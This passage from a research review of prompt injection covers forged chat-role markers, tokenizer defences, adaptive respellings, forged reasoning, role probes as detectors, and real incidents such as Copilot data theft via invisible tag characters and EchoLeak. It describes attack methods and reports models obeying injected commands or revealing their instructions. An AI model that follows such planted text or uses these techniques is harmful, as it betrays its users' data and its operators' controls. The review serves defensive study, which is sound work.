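
Another apparent conflict comes from *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026), which put untrusted text in a user message and asked five open models to do simple tasks with it, such as judging its sentiment. An injected command to output a certain string succeeded 62.4% of the time with no markers, 92.8% with forged markers written as ordinary text, and 99.9% with reserved tokens as markers. The markers' appearance therefore added 30.4 points, and the reserved tokens added only 7.1 more.

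The result changed when Yang and colleagues added a warning to the system message, telling the model to treat the user message as data and ignore any instructions in it:

| Model | No markers | Ordinary text | Reserved | No markers, warned | Ordinary text, warned | Reserved, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 50% | 98% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3% | 67% | 100% | 0% | 23% | 99% |
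| Gemma 4 31B | 58% | 99% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90% | 98% | 100% | 65% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped almost every plain command but almost no command that followed reserved markers. This makes sense if the reserved markers ended the user message, because the warning would not apply to text after that point. On GPT-OSS, the attacks nearly always worked even without the reserved token, so adding it could hardly raise the success rate.

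The two studies are consistent if reserved tokens have the most effect when a model would otherwise resist the injected command. Zhan and colleagues placed their attacks in tool results, where models have been trained to be wary of commands, while Yang and colleagues used user messages, which models given no warning would be likely to follow. The cases with resistance matter most for defending an agent, since nobody should deploy one that obeys any command it reads.

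### Turning forged markers into ordinary text

These results suggest a simple defence, which is never to convert text from outsiders into reserved tokens. The transformers library option that Willison demonstrated is meant to do this, but Hugging Face leaves it off by default.

Yang and colleagues examined 256 tokenizers from popular open models. With default settings, every one of them turned forged markers into reserved tokens. 99.6% also did so when the researchers used the library's function for assembling conversations, which Willison had hoped would deal with the problem by itself.

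Turning the option on gives only partial protection, because it affects only tokens that the model's developer has declared "special" in a configuration file, and many developers don't include the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the models, the option left such markers untouched. Yang and colleagues, who counted differently, found that 56.6% of their 256 tokenizers remained open to forgery with the option on. The option protected every tokenizer they tested from Meta, Google and OpenAI, but only 15% of those in the Qwen family.

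This omission is unfortunate because untrusted text reaches agents mainly through tool results. To measure its effect, Zhan and colleagues built a forged message using only tool markers, which ended the real tool result and began a fake one. Reserved tokens raised the forged message's success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models that had such markers, but its success rates were still 18 to 51 points lower than those of a fake system message.

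Both groups wrote encoders that fix this vulnerability. The encoders tokenize untrusted text separately, using a copy of the tokenizer that cannot recognise reserved strings. Yang and colleagues tested 16,415 altered spellings of markers. Without protection, 27.3% produced a reserved token. With the library's option on, 5.1% still did, and with the new encoder none did.

The change doesn't alter the text, and it seems to have little effect on normal use. Zhan and colleagues' encoder produced the same tokens as the normal one for all 545 harmless AgentDojo tool results they checked. Agents completed 69.0% of user tasks with it and 64.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the developer has to know which parts of the prompt are untrusted, and the implementation is easy to get wrong. One obvious shortcut works on the markers a developer would probably test, but silently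 deletes emoji.

Keeping out reserved tokens can also make attacks more successful. When Yang and colleagues used fake system messages without the warning, the average success rate rose from 46.9% to 68.0% once the markers became ordinary text. This is probably because the reserved markers had moved the command into a separate system message, followed by an empty user message. With the markers as ordinary text, the command stayed in the real user message that the model was answering.

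### An attacker who searches for substitutes

An attacker who knows about the defence can stop using the real markers. Zhan and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack. For each model, they generated between 115 and 133 alternative spellings of the markers, none of which produced a reserved token. They tried all of them on one set of cases, chose the best, and then measured it on cases that had played no part in the choice. They also tested six simple respellings that they had fixed in advance. These are the direct-harm results:

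| Model | No defence | Defence, six fixed respellings | Defence, best from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

The defence removed 45 to 52 points on the first three models against the fixed respellings, but at most 12.2 points on any model against the search. The best substitutes for those three models were ordinary tokens with vectors close to the reserved marker's, as expected from the vector experiment on Llama. Such tokens don't need to look like a marker, so a filter that searches for marker-like text could miss them.

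An attacker who targets an agent built on an open model could run this search. Finding neighbouring vectors requires the model's weights, which anyone can download, and trying about 130 spellings takes little compute. The search would be harder against a commercial model whose vectors are secret, although an attacker could still test different spellings through its public interface.

Keeping weights secret and designing tokenizers carefully has not been enough to protect commercial models from forged markers in ordinary text. Discussing Zhan and colleagues' results, Edelman and colleagues argue that such markers still work well on recent models if the attacker designs them properly. In their own tool-use tests, published in October 2026, fake user messages with markers made only of text succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The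 attacker's commands in those tests were harmless tasks of the same kind as the user's, so the models had less reason to refuse them than they would a request to steal data.

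## Experiments on how models decide who is speaking

Forged role markers made of ordinary characters affect models, so models must use clues other than reserved tokens to judge who is speaking. Attack success rates don't show which clues they use. A model may obey a command that a third party planted in tool output because it mistakes the command for the user's, or because it recognises the source and obeys anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers have examined models' internal activity, asked models who wrote what, and given them conflicting instructions from different sources.

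### Measuring the role a model perceives

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built role probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a token's activation which role the model assigns to it.

The obvious way to train such a probe is on real conversations with labelled messages. But users tend to ask questions and tools tend to return data, so the probe could score well just by detecting questions. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of web text and similar material that belonged to no conversation, and placed a copy of each passage inside the markers of each of five roles. The words were identical in every copy, so the probe could only learn how the markers changed the activations. For a token $t$ with activation $h_t$, the probe's estimate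 that the model places it in a user message is

$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

Ye and colleagues define "Toolness" and "Systemness" in the same way, and use "CoTness" for the reasoning role, after "chain of thought".

The researchers first tried the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with the correct markers and 83% with every marker removed. When they put the whole conversation inside a single user message, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and 2% Userness. The probes had learned only from markers, yet they responded to the style of the writing, which suggests that the model represents markers and style in much the same way.

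Ye and colleagues ran the test closest to an injection on four open models, using 200 real conversations. They measured the Userness of the users' own words, first with correct markers and then with the whole conversation inside tool markers.

| Model | Userness, correct markers | Userness, tool markers | Toolness, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
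| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the markers had decided the matter, Userness would have fallen to about zero. It fell by 3 to 12 points.

An accurate probe doesn't always reveal much about a model. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) trained probes that identified the source of text with 97.5% to 100% accuracy. The probes relied mostly on the formatting: they did almost as well on the input layer, before the network had processed any context, and no better than chance once Leong removed the delimiters. Ye and colleagues' probes kept working without markers, but the scores matter for security only if they predict what the model does.

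### From perceived role to obedience

Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. They kept the command's wording the same and used 212 templates to vary the text around it. Some templates labelled the command in plain English as written by the user or a tool, some imitated the chat markers of other models, and some gave no sign of a role.

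In 1,000 attempts, researchers measured the average Userness of the command, excluding the template and the rest of the page. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the collection but all of the top 5% by Userness.

Ye and colleagues used a regression to check whether those templates were simply more persuasive and Userness only happened to rise with them. Userness still predicted success when the regression accounted for the role each template declared. Its coefficient was 6.01, so a 10-point increase in Userness went with odds of success about 1.8 times as high. This is good evidence that the probe measures something relevant, but the researchers changed the text and not the activations, so some other property of the text could have raised both Userness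 and the success rate. All these attempts used the same model and the same command.

Ye and colleagues also tested forged reasoning. A model normally acts on its earlier conclusions without rechecking them, so text that passes for its own reasoning can gain more trust than a user's request. The researchers used another model to write passages in the style of the target model's reasoning, each concluding that a forbidden request was allowed, and added them to 313 harmful requests in user messages.

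Forged reasoning raised the success rate across six OpenAI models from between 0% and 4% to an average of about 60%. The three GPT-5 models were the most resistant, with rates of 17% to 52%. Forged reasoning hidden in web pages also got agents to send out secrets in 56% to 70% of trials. An ordinary injected command succeeded in 26% of trials on gpt-oss-20b and in at most 2% on every other model. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones, at 60% and 63%.

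The style of the argument mattered far more. When the auxiliary model reworded each forgery to keep its argument but remove the target's characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues also removed parts of the style separately:

| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns changed | 75% | 58% |
| Most typical two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
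| Clipped sentences turned into normal prose | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style removed | 20% | 10% |

They describe this breakdown as results for gpt-oss-20b, but that model's success rate in the main test was above 80%, so the last column may be an average over several models. The pattern is clear either way, and is stronger evidence than the agent test because the argument stayed roughly the same. Rewording could have weakened some arguments, but that seems unlikely to explain a 51-point fall, since absurd arguments worked as well as plausible ones.

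Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that most leading commercial models could resist this attack by June 2026. They think these models learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, without getting better at perceiving roles. They also describe role confusion without an attacker, in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and treats it in later turns as a real instruction. An agent that does this could approve its own request to take a risky action.

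### Fake user messages in newer models

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues tested newer commercial models and reached a different view of which clues matter. In one experiment, they used AgentDojo attacks that combined user-like wording and forged markers to test whether a model treats a forged user message like a genuine one. They couldn't tell this from the attack success rate alone, because a model may refuse or fail at some of AgentDojo's malicious tasks even when the user asks for them, so they also ran a control in which the real user requested the attacker's task.

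| Model | Task done when injected | Task done when the user asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

The ratio in the last column compares how often a model did the attacker's tasks when the attacker asked with how often it did them when the user asked. For Claude Opus 5 the ratio was 103.6%, so the model did these tasks about as often for the attacker as for the user, although the attack succeeded only 29.7% of the time. Edelman and colleagues doubt that Opus 5 obeys injections more than users, since the difference is within the margin of error. A model can therefore have a low attack success rate even if it completely fails to distinguish the attacker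 from the user. If it refuses most of the attacker's tasks no matter who asks, it will seem resistant until an attacker asks for something it would do for its user.

These attacks had an advantage because the tool results contained the attacker's text without escaping, whereas AgentDojo normally escapes it in YAML. In follow-up tests, escaping helped somewhat, but how much depended on the format. With YAML, GPT-5.4 still did the attacker's tasks 86.6% as often as the user's control requests, but the attack didn't succeed on Opus 5. With JSON that escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5.

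Resistance also varied between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model to show much resistance in the researchers' simpler tool-use tests, but its ratio on AgentDojo was among the highest.

### Wording against markers

The AgentDojo attacks imitated both the user's wording and the markers, so they can't show which one fooled the models. Edelman and colleagues designed a test called "Who Said What" to separate the two. They gave a model a conversation, quoted a few words that occurred only once in it, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. They compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

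The misleading-content version merged several consecutive messages from a real agent conversation into one, with no markers between them, so a user's words might appear in the middle of a tool message. The fake-structure version filled every message with random web text, so that the wording gave no clue about the speaker, and inserted forged markers. This version tested several styles of marker on each model and reported the most effective.

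Gemini 3.6 Flash made mistakes when given fake structure, but almost never when given misleading content. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure. Few models seemed to rely on the genuine markers alone.

How much each model relies on each clue is less certain. Edelman and colleagues found that the results depended on how they worded the question, and they don't claim that a model weighs the clues the same way in every context. A model's answer when asked who is speaking may also differ from the judgement it makes when deciding whether to act. Still, the result for Gemini 3.6 Flash is hard to explain if style always decides the role.

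### What models learn in training

Some defensive training teaches models to recognise attacks but not to tell who is speaking. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Illusion of Role Separation* with a version of GPT-3.5 they had fine-tuned to respect the instruction hierarchy. They gave it a system message that restricted what it could do, then added an order to ignore the restrictions.

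The model should refuse that order when it is in the user's message, but has much better reason to comply when it is in the system message, because the operator has then lifted its own restriction. The original model refused 100% of requests when the order was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning, the model refused 99.8% and 99.2%. Training made it refuse more often overall, but the speaker's role now made almost no difference.

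Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, so it couldn't learn to recognise attack phrases. In each, the user's text could pass for either an instruction or data, and the correct reply treated it as data. The model learned a shortcut based on the type of task, although it appeared to have learned the distinction. It had always seen tasks such as grammar checking in the system message, so it followed them as instructions even when they came from the user. Swapping the contents of the system and user messages left its replies largely unchanged.

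Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the model's resistance from 33% to 96% on one set of attacks that tried to extract the system prompt. But the model then used another shortcut, treating whatever was nearest the start of the conversation as the instruction. Placing a few harmless sentences before the main instruction cut the model's accuracy on a simple attack from 100% to less than 50%. Changing only the position numbers that the network uses to keep track of word order also made the model less likely to follow the instruction.

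Ye and colleagues found a similar effect of position in gpt-oss-20b. Unmarked text at the start of a conversation scored close to 100% on Systemness, while a real system prompt that began at the hundredth token scored about 5%.

Adding training examples can fix a known shortcut, but Wang and colleagues expected new shortcuts to keep appearing. They tried to make the boundary between the system and user text easier to detect by leaving a gap of several hundred in the position numbers between them. With the original training data, this gap raised resistance to the extraction attacks from 33% to 62% on Llama and from 70% to 92% on Gemma 2. It helped less against task hijacking, where resistance rose from 33% to 37% on Llama and from 37% to 50% on Gemma 2.

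Edelman and colleagues built a toy model to examine how training might make a model switch from relying on one bad clue to relying on another. It was a small two-layer network that read conversations made of random tokens. The tokens in user and tool messages came from different distributions, which stood in for style, and the correct reply depended on whether the latest message was from a user or a tool.

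The network's training had three stages:

1. It read conversations in which 90% had no markers and 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens.
2. It learned to reply in clean conversations with genuine reserved markers.
3. It received adversarial training, in which half of the conversations contained a user or tool message with the other role's style, along with the correct replies.

After the second stage, a tool message written in the user's style fooled the network, but forged markers alone rarely did. After the third stage, the network was fooled by forged markers and no longer by style. An attack that combined the two worked after both stages. The network's attention shifted accordingly, from nearby content to the latest role word that seemed to start a message, whether the marker before that word was genuine or forged.

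The design made this result more likely, because the first stage taught the network that markers made of ordinary tokens mark real messages. Real models probably learn something similar from chat transcripts on the web, but nobody knows how strongly. Edelman and colleagues therefore repeated the idea with Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned one copy on the "Who Said What" task to resist misleading content and another to resist forged markers. The table gives the accuracy of each copy on injections that hadn't appeared in its training:

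| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

The training worked well against new examples of the same kind of attack but barely helped against the other kind. Edelman and colleagues accept that training on both kinds might stop the attacks they studied, but warn that more sophisticated ones could still get through. Wang and colleagues similarly expected new shortcuts.

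### When instructions conflict

Another approach is to give a model two harmless but conflicting instructions and observe which one it follows. This measures how much authority the model gives each speaker more directly than asking it who is speaking, but a model may identify the speaker correctly and still give that speaker's instructions little weight.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open models in *Position, Role or Label?*, collecting nearly 1.9 million replies. A typical task asked for structured output and included up to five instructions, each requiring a different way of writing the field names. The researchers kept the instructions' wording fixed while changing their position, their actual message role, and a plain-text label naming their source. The percentages below count only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

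When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. A message boundary can therefore change which instruction a model follows, even when neither speaker has authority over the other. This may partly explain why a forged boundary helps an attacker whose text comes later.

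The system role gave less protection than the instruction hierarchy promises. An operator's instruction at the start of the system message won only 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later lines on Qwen 3 models and 12% to 42% on Qwen 3.5. It won 63% on gpt-oss-20b and 76% on gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained to follow the hierarchy. (On gpt-oss, Laddha and colleagues put these instructions in the developer message.)

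Laddha and colleagues also moved the operator's line into a user message, labeled as the operator's policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the line over the conflicting instruction more often there than in the genuine system message, by 6 to 49 points. A genuine role seems unlikely to reduce a speaker's authority, and the line's position may explain the result instead. Chat templates put the descriptions of the available tools in the system or developer message, so moving the line changed its position relative to them. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, no model followed the line less often in the system message.

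When two instructions conflict, users would rarely learn about it from the reply. A search for key phrases found that at most 2.92% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of conflicting rules, such as replying in JSON or in plain prose. They measured how much more often a model followed a rule when it was in the system message than when it came first in a user message containing both rules. Three models followed the rule more often when it was in the system message, by as much as 45 points for Gemma 4 31B. Two showed little difference, and three followed it less often. The largest drop was for Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system message's rule in 10% of conflicts, 29 points below the user-message baseline.

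Before Llama began to reply, a probe of its activations could nevertheless predict which rule it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier that knew only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to change which rule Llama followed by adding a fixed direction to the activations. The best direction raised obedience to the system's rule from 13.2% to 53.0% on four of the conflicts, although adding a direction had no effect in two of the eight arrangements they tested. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience only to 15.6%.

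A probe can predict a model's behaviour very well without identifying what causes it. Userness is linked to attack success, but Ye and colleagues didn't test whether changing Userness inside the model would change its behaviour, so Userness may not be the cause.

### Does style dominate?

Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides markers, while Edelman and colleagues conclude that models mix several clues in different proportions. The second view fits the evidence better, although the two groups disagree partly over terms. In the agent test by Ye and colleagues, the five templates that gave the command the highest Userness all imitated chat markers, which Edelman and colleagues would count as structure. Position also affected the role that gpt-oss-20b perceived. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that style isn't the only clue but call it dominant.

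Even on the probed models, genuine roles seem to matter more than one would expect from the probe scores. When Laddha and colleagues placed a policy after the competing line, the two gpt-oss models followed the policy about 88% of the time if it was in a genuine developer message, but only 54% to 63% of the time if it was labelled text in a user message. The tool descriptions may explain some of this gap too. The identity gap on Llama 3.1 is harder to attribute to other causes, since changing only the markers' tokens made a difference of 58 points.

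A probe could miss this influence because it measures one pattern in the activations, and the model may store information about the marker elsewhere. The claim that style dominates therefore fairly summarizes the probe readings on four open models, but it is too strong as a claim about models in general.

Style is only part of the problem, so training a model on tool results written in the user's style until they no longer fool it isn't a complete defence. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B in roughly this way, and forged markers in the model's own format still worked every time.

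### Role probes as detectors

Ye and colleagues left open whether role probes could detect injections before a model replies. The idea is attractive because the serving software always has a record of each message's true role. If a message is labeled as tool output but the probe indicates that the model represents part of it as the user's, the software can treat the mismatch as an error and stop before the model acts.

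Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each passage. This method flagged every injection in 1,000 conversations on both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, but it required extra computation. An attacker could also add a sentence telling the model what to answer, which cut detection to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen. A role probe still caught every injection in the same conversations because it doesn't rely on the model's answer.

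Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on conversations they generated, in which the messages contained random tokens between genuine markers. The probes learned to separate tool messages from user and assistant messages, using the activations of all layers together. Ye and colleagues had trained on single messages, and Edelman and colleagues credit much of the improvement to using whole conversations. For each model, their probes did better than the best of more than 100 versions based on the earlier method. They also did better than probes trained on actual injections, although their own training data contained no injections.

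The new probes detected more than 99% of the injections on both models, with no false alarms. The test covered several kinds of role spoofing, from text that only imitated the user's wording to complete forged messages. It included only examples that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, which makes sense because the model could resist the others without help.

The absence of false alarms is less conclusive, because the test contained 2,156 clean samples and a detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would still have about a 12% chance of flagging none of them. A busy agent reads far more tool results than that. The experiments also didn't include an attack optimised to fool the probe, which an attacker could attempt on any model with public weights.

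Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work for the security company Operant AI, got weaker results with role probes in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* They compared five methods for detecting injections from a model's activations or attention. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so guessing would score 0.5. Their version of the role probe scored 0.707 on a Qwen model and 0.770 on a Gemma model. It did better on attacks that succeeded (0.822 and 0.802) than on those that failed (0.631 and 0.757), which supports the link between role confusion and obedience.

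This is a poor test of Edelman and colleagues' detector for three reasons. Gupta and Tembey's probe measured how much the text resembled a system message, whereas an injection in an email more often imitates the user. They also put the untrusted text inside the user message, so no genuine marker separated it from the task. Finally, some of their attacks didn't imitate anybody, and a role probe isn't designed to find those.

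Attention Tracker, which measures how much the model's attention moves away from the trusted instruction, was the best at detecting successful attacks, with scores of 0.949 and 0.887. It doesn't depend on the attacker impersonating anyone.

That is an important advantage, because Edelman and colleagues' probes can detect only role spoofing. If an agent correctly identifies a stranger's false invoice as tool output but still pays it, there is no mismatch for the probes to detect.

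## Flaws in products and attacks found in circulation

Security researchers have made several of these attacks work on commercial products. Others have searched websites, emails and job applications for injections already in use. The demonstrations show what an attacker could gain but involve no real victims. The searches found many injections, although website owners seem to have written a large share of them to detect or disrupt programs that copy their pages.

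### Stealing data through an invisible link

In August 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how one email could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and documents. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on Rehberger's blog, describes these steps:

1. The attacker sends an email or shares a document that contains instructions for Copilot.
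2. The user asks Copilot about it.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and searches for another message without asking the user first.
4. Copilot writes the contents of that message in tag characters and adds them to a link to the attacker's website.
5. The user clicks the link, which sends the hidden text to the attacker.

The tag characters hid the stolen data in a link, rather than hiding the instructions. The link looked short and harmless on screen, but clicking it sent the whole address, including the invisible data. In Rehberger's demonstrations, this data included sales figures and login codes for Slack, a workplace messaging service.

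Rehberger's email also contained a short example of text in tag characters to help Copilot do the encoding. Graves had put such hints in the system prompt, but this one came from an outsider's email.

In January 2024, Rehberger reported only the problem with tag characters, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. In February, he sent Microsoft the complete attack, and Microsoft opened an internal case three days later. By July, the attack no longer worked. Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links, but Microsoft didn't explain what it had changed. Injected instructions could still influence Copilot after the fix.

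### Invisible instructions in Windsurf and Gemini

Rehberger's next example used tag characters to hide the instructions themselves. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* (2025) describes a file that looks empty in Windsurf, a code editor with an AI agent. When the agent read the file while running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it followed the hidden instructions and called a web tool. Windsurf's own model, SWE-1, seemed to receive the characters but couldn't interpret them as instructions.

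This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't contradict the low rates Graves found for models without hints. But it shows an agent obeying invisible text in a file, a setting Graves didn't test. Rehberger also notes that OpenAI generally handles tag characters in its models or its developer interface, which would help explain GPT-5.2's near-zero results for tag characters in Graves's tests.

Rehberger reported the problem to Windsurf on May 30, 2025. The company acknowledged the report within days but didn't answer further questions. After Rehberger began publishing a series on flaws in AI products, Windsurf said it was planning fixes. Rehberger considers invisible instructions less serious than an agent's ability to call tools without approval, because hiding an instruction mainly makes an attack harder to notice. The makers of two other coding assistants, Amp and Amazon Q Developer, have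 already dealt with the hidden characters in their software.

In September 2025, the security company FireTail reported a similar problem in Google's Gemini, which can read a user's calendar and email. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by the researcher vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation whose title looks like "Meeting" but also contains hidden characters. Gemini receives these characters when it reads the event to the user, and vict0ni presents this as a way to impersonate someone.

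Google refused to fix the problem, according to the security news site BeyondMachines. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reply that the attack "can only result in social engineering", which means deceiving a person. FireTail found the same weakness in Grok and DeepSeek, but not in ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. Rehberger and Graves, however, got Claude models to follow instructions written in tag characters. They reached the models through other software, so the results may differ because each product prepares its input differently.

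Google had responded similarly to instructions hidden by formatting. The security company HiddenLayer sent an email with instructions in white text, which made Gemini for Workspace display a message of the attacker's choosing. Google marked HiddenLayer's report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Tom's Hardware describes a related attack from Mozilla's 0din, a programme for finding flaws in AI systems. When a user asked Gemini to summarise an email, hidden text in the email made Gemini include a warning that the user's account had been compromised.

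### Impersonation in live products

Attackers can also imitate a trusted speaker in a live product without forging any markers. *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Willison, 2024) collects Michael Bargury's demonstrations from the security conference DEF CON. In one, a user asked Copilot to summarise an email that contained hidden text. The text included an apology for a mistake in Copilot's earlier instructions, worded as if it came from the person who wrote them. Copilot then helped the attacker steal data. The wording alone gave the text its authority, as in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

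In another demonstration, Bargury got Copilot to reveal its instructions by asking for them encoded with each letter shifted by one place, even though the instructions told Copilot to refuse to discuss them.

Damianakis and Psounis analysed 13 incidents that researchers and companies disclosed between 2024 and 2026. In one, an attack that took data from Slack's AI assistant combined an instruction with a fake error message. This is a form of role spoofing, because error messages normally come from the software.

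EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, stole data without the user clicking anything. The attacker sent an email that addressed its instructions to the human recipient, described them as routine steps and asked the reader not to mention the email. This wording helped the email get past a filter meant to catch injections. The filter had to infer whom the instructions were for, even though the characters and the sender were clear.

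An attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, let an outsider run commands on a developer's computer. The basic version put a plain instruction in a source code comment. A variant wrote the instruction in invisible Unicode characters, which made the attack harder to see but were not needed for it to work.

### Do these reports describe vulnerabilities?

Google's position has some merit. A stranger can already send a misleading invitation or a false security warning without an AI model. Prompt injection also has no complete fix, so a company that treated every successful example as a separate flaw would never finish fixing them. For example, if Google removed tag characters from Gemini's input, an attacker could still use white text.

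An assistant can make deception much easier. A warning in Gemini's summary of an email seems to come from Google's product rather than an unknown sender. A suspicious user who opens the original email won't find the text that produced the warning, because it is invisible.

These reports combine two faults that are easier to judge separately. The software gives the model text that it doesn't show the user, and the model follows instructions in that text. Nobody knows how to prevent the second fault completely, but vendors can do a lot about the first with ordinary code, as the vendors of the two coding assistants did. The flaw can be rated as less severe because an attacker must also deceive a person, but it should still be fixed.

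Severity also depends on what else the product can do. Microsoft had some reason to rate the January 2024 report as low severity, because tag characters alone didn't send data anywhere. Less than a month later, they were one step in a working attack that stole data. A dismissed flaw could similarly become more serious in any assistant that later gains new tools.

An attack seems more likely to count as a vulnerability when it doesn't depend on persuading a person. EchoLeak and the GitHub Copilot attack both have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Most vendors rejected LayerX's report about deceptive fonts because the attack relies on persuading a person, which is the same reason Google gave FireTail.

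### Injections on the public web

Khodayari searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Reviewers then removed tutorials and articles about prompt injection from the results.

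That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, from only 285 hosts. The websites' operators were responsible for 80.6% of the injections, and outsiders had planted 1.8% through comments or forum posts. Most of the rest were in material that other people had placed on a platform, such as job postings.

Khodayari then used two search services for internet-connected servers to find more examples, which brought the total to 15,387. These extra examples came from targeted searches, so they say nothing about how common injections are, but they help to show what people want from them. An injection can have more than one purpose:

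| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Override instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a website, product or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Khodayari classifies disruption as offensive, but the most common instruction was for the AI to return random numbers, and the main targets were programs that copy websites. A website owner who adds such an instruction may well be defending the site's content, though the people running those programs might see it as an attack.

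About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, lines of information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. Many AI tools extract only the text of a page, so their models would never receive these instructions.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a similar search of several editions of Common Crawl. Google searched for known phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

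This increase is hard to interpret because Google doesn't give the number of injections in either month. Common Crawl's monthly editions contain 2 to 3 billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for their size. If the number of malicious injections was small, a few new websites could also account for much of the rise.

Most of the malicious examples seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual website owners. Some were meant to make an AI assistant delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. Google found few signs that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods for stealing data that researchers published in 2025.

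Security companies have found more varied attacks by looking for suspicious pages directly. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that attackers used 22 techniques to place instructions in pages, including visual concealment and obfuscation, according to OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, a summary of Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*. Unit 42 also found what it believes is the first attempt to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

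Forcepoint, another security company, found ten injections on live websites, some of which imitated the tags around a system prompt. According to OffSeq's summary of that work, several sites shared the same templates, which suggests organised activity. The fake tags show that people have tried role spoofing outside the laboratory, but not that it worked on any agent.

The two Common Crawl searches can't show how common encoded injections are. They looked for recognisable phrases, so they could miss the same phrases written in tag characters, Base64 or look-alike letters. A website can also send an injection only to visitors it identifies as AI agents, so the archive's crawler could receive a harmless page.

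### Two campaigns aimed at AI agents

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns with clearer criminal aims. One used fake documentation for a Python library, with keywords meant to rank it high in search results. The page told AI agents that they could fix an error by paying $3 for a licence key.

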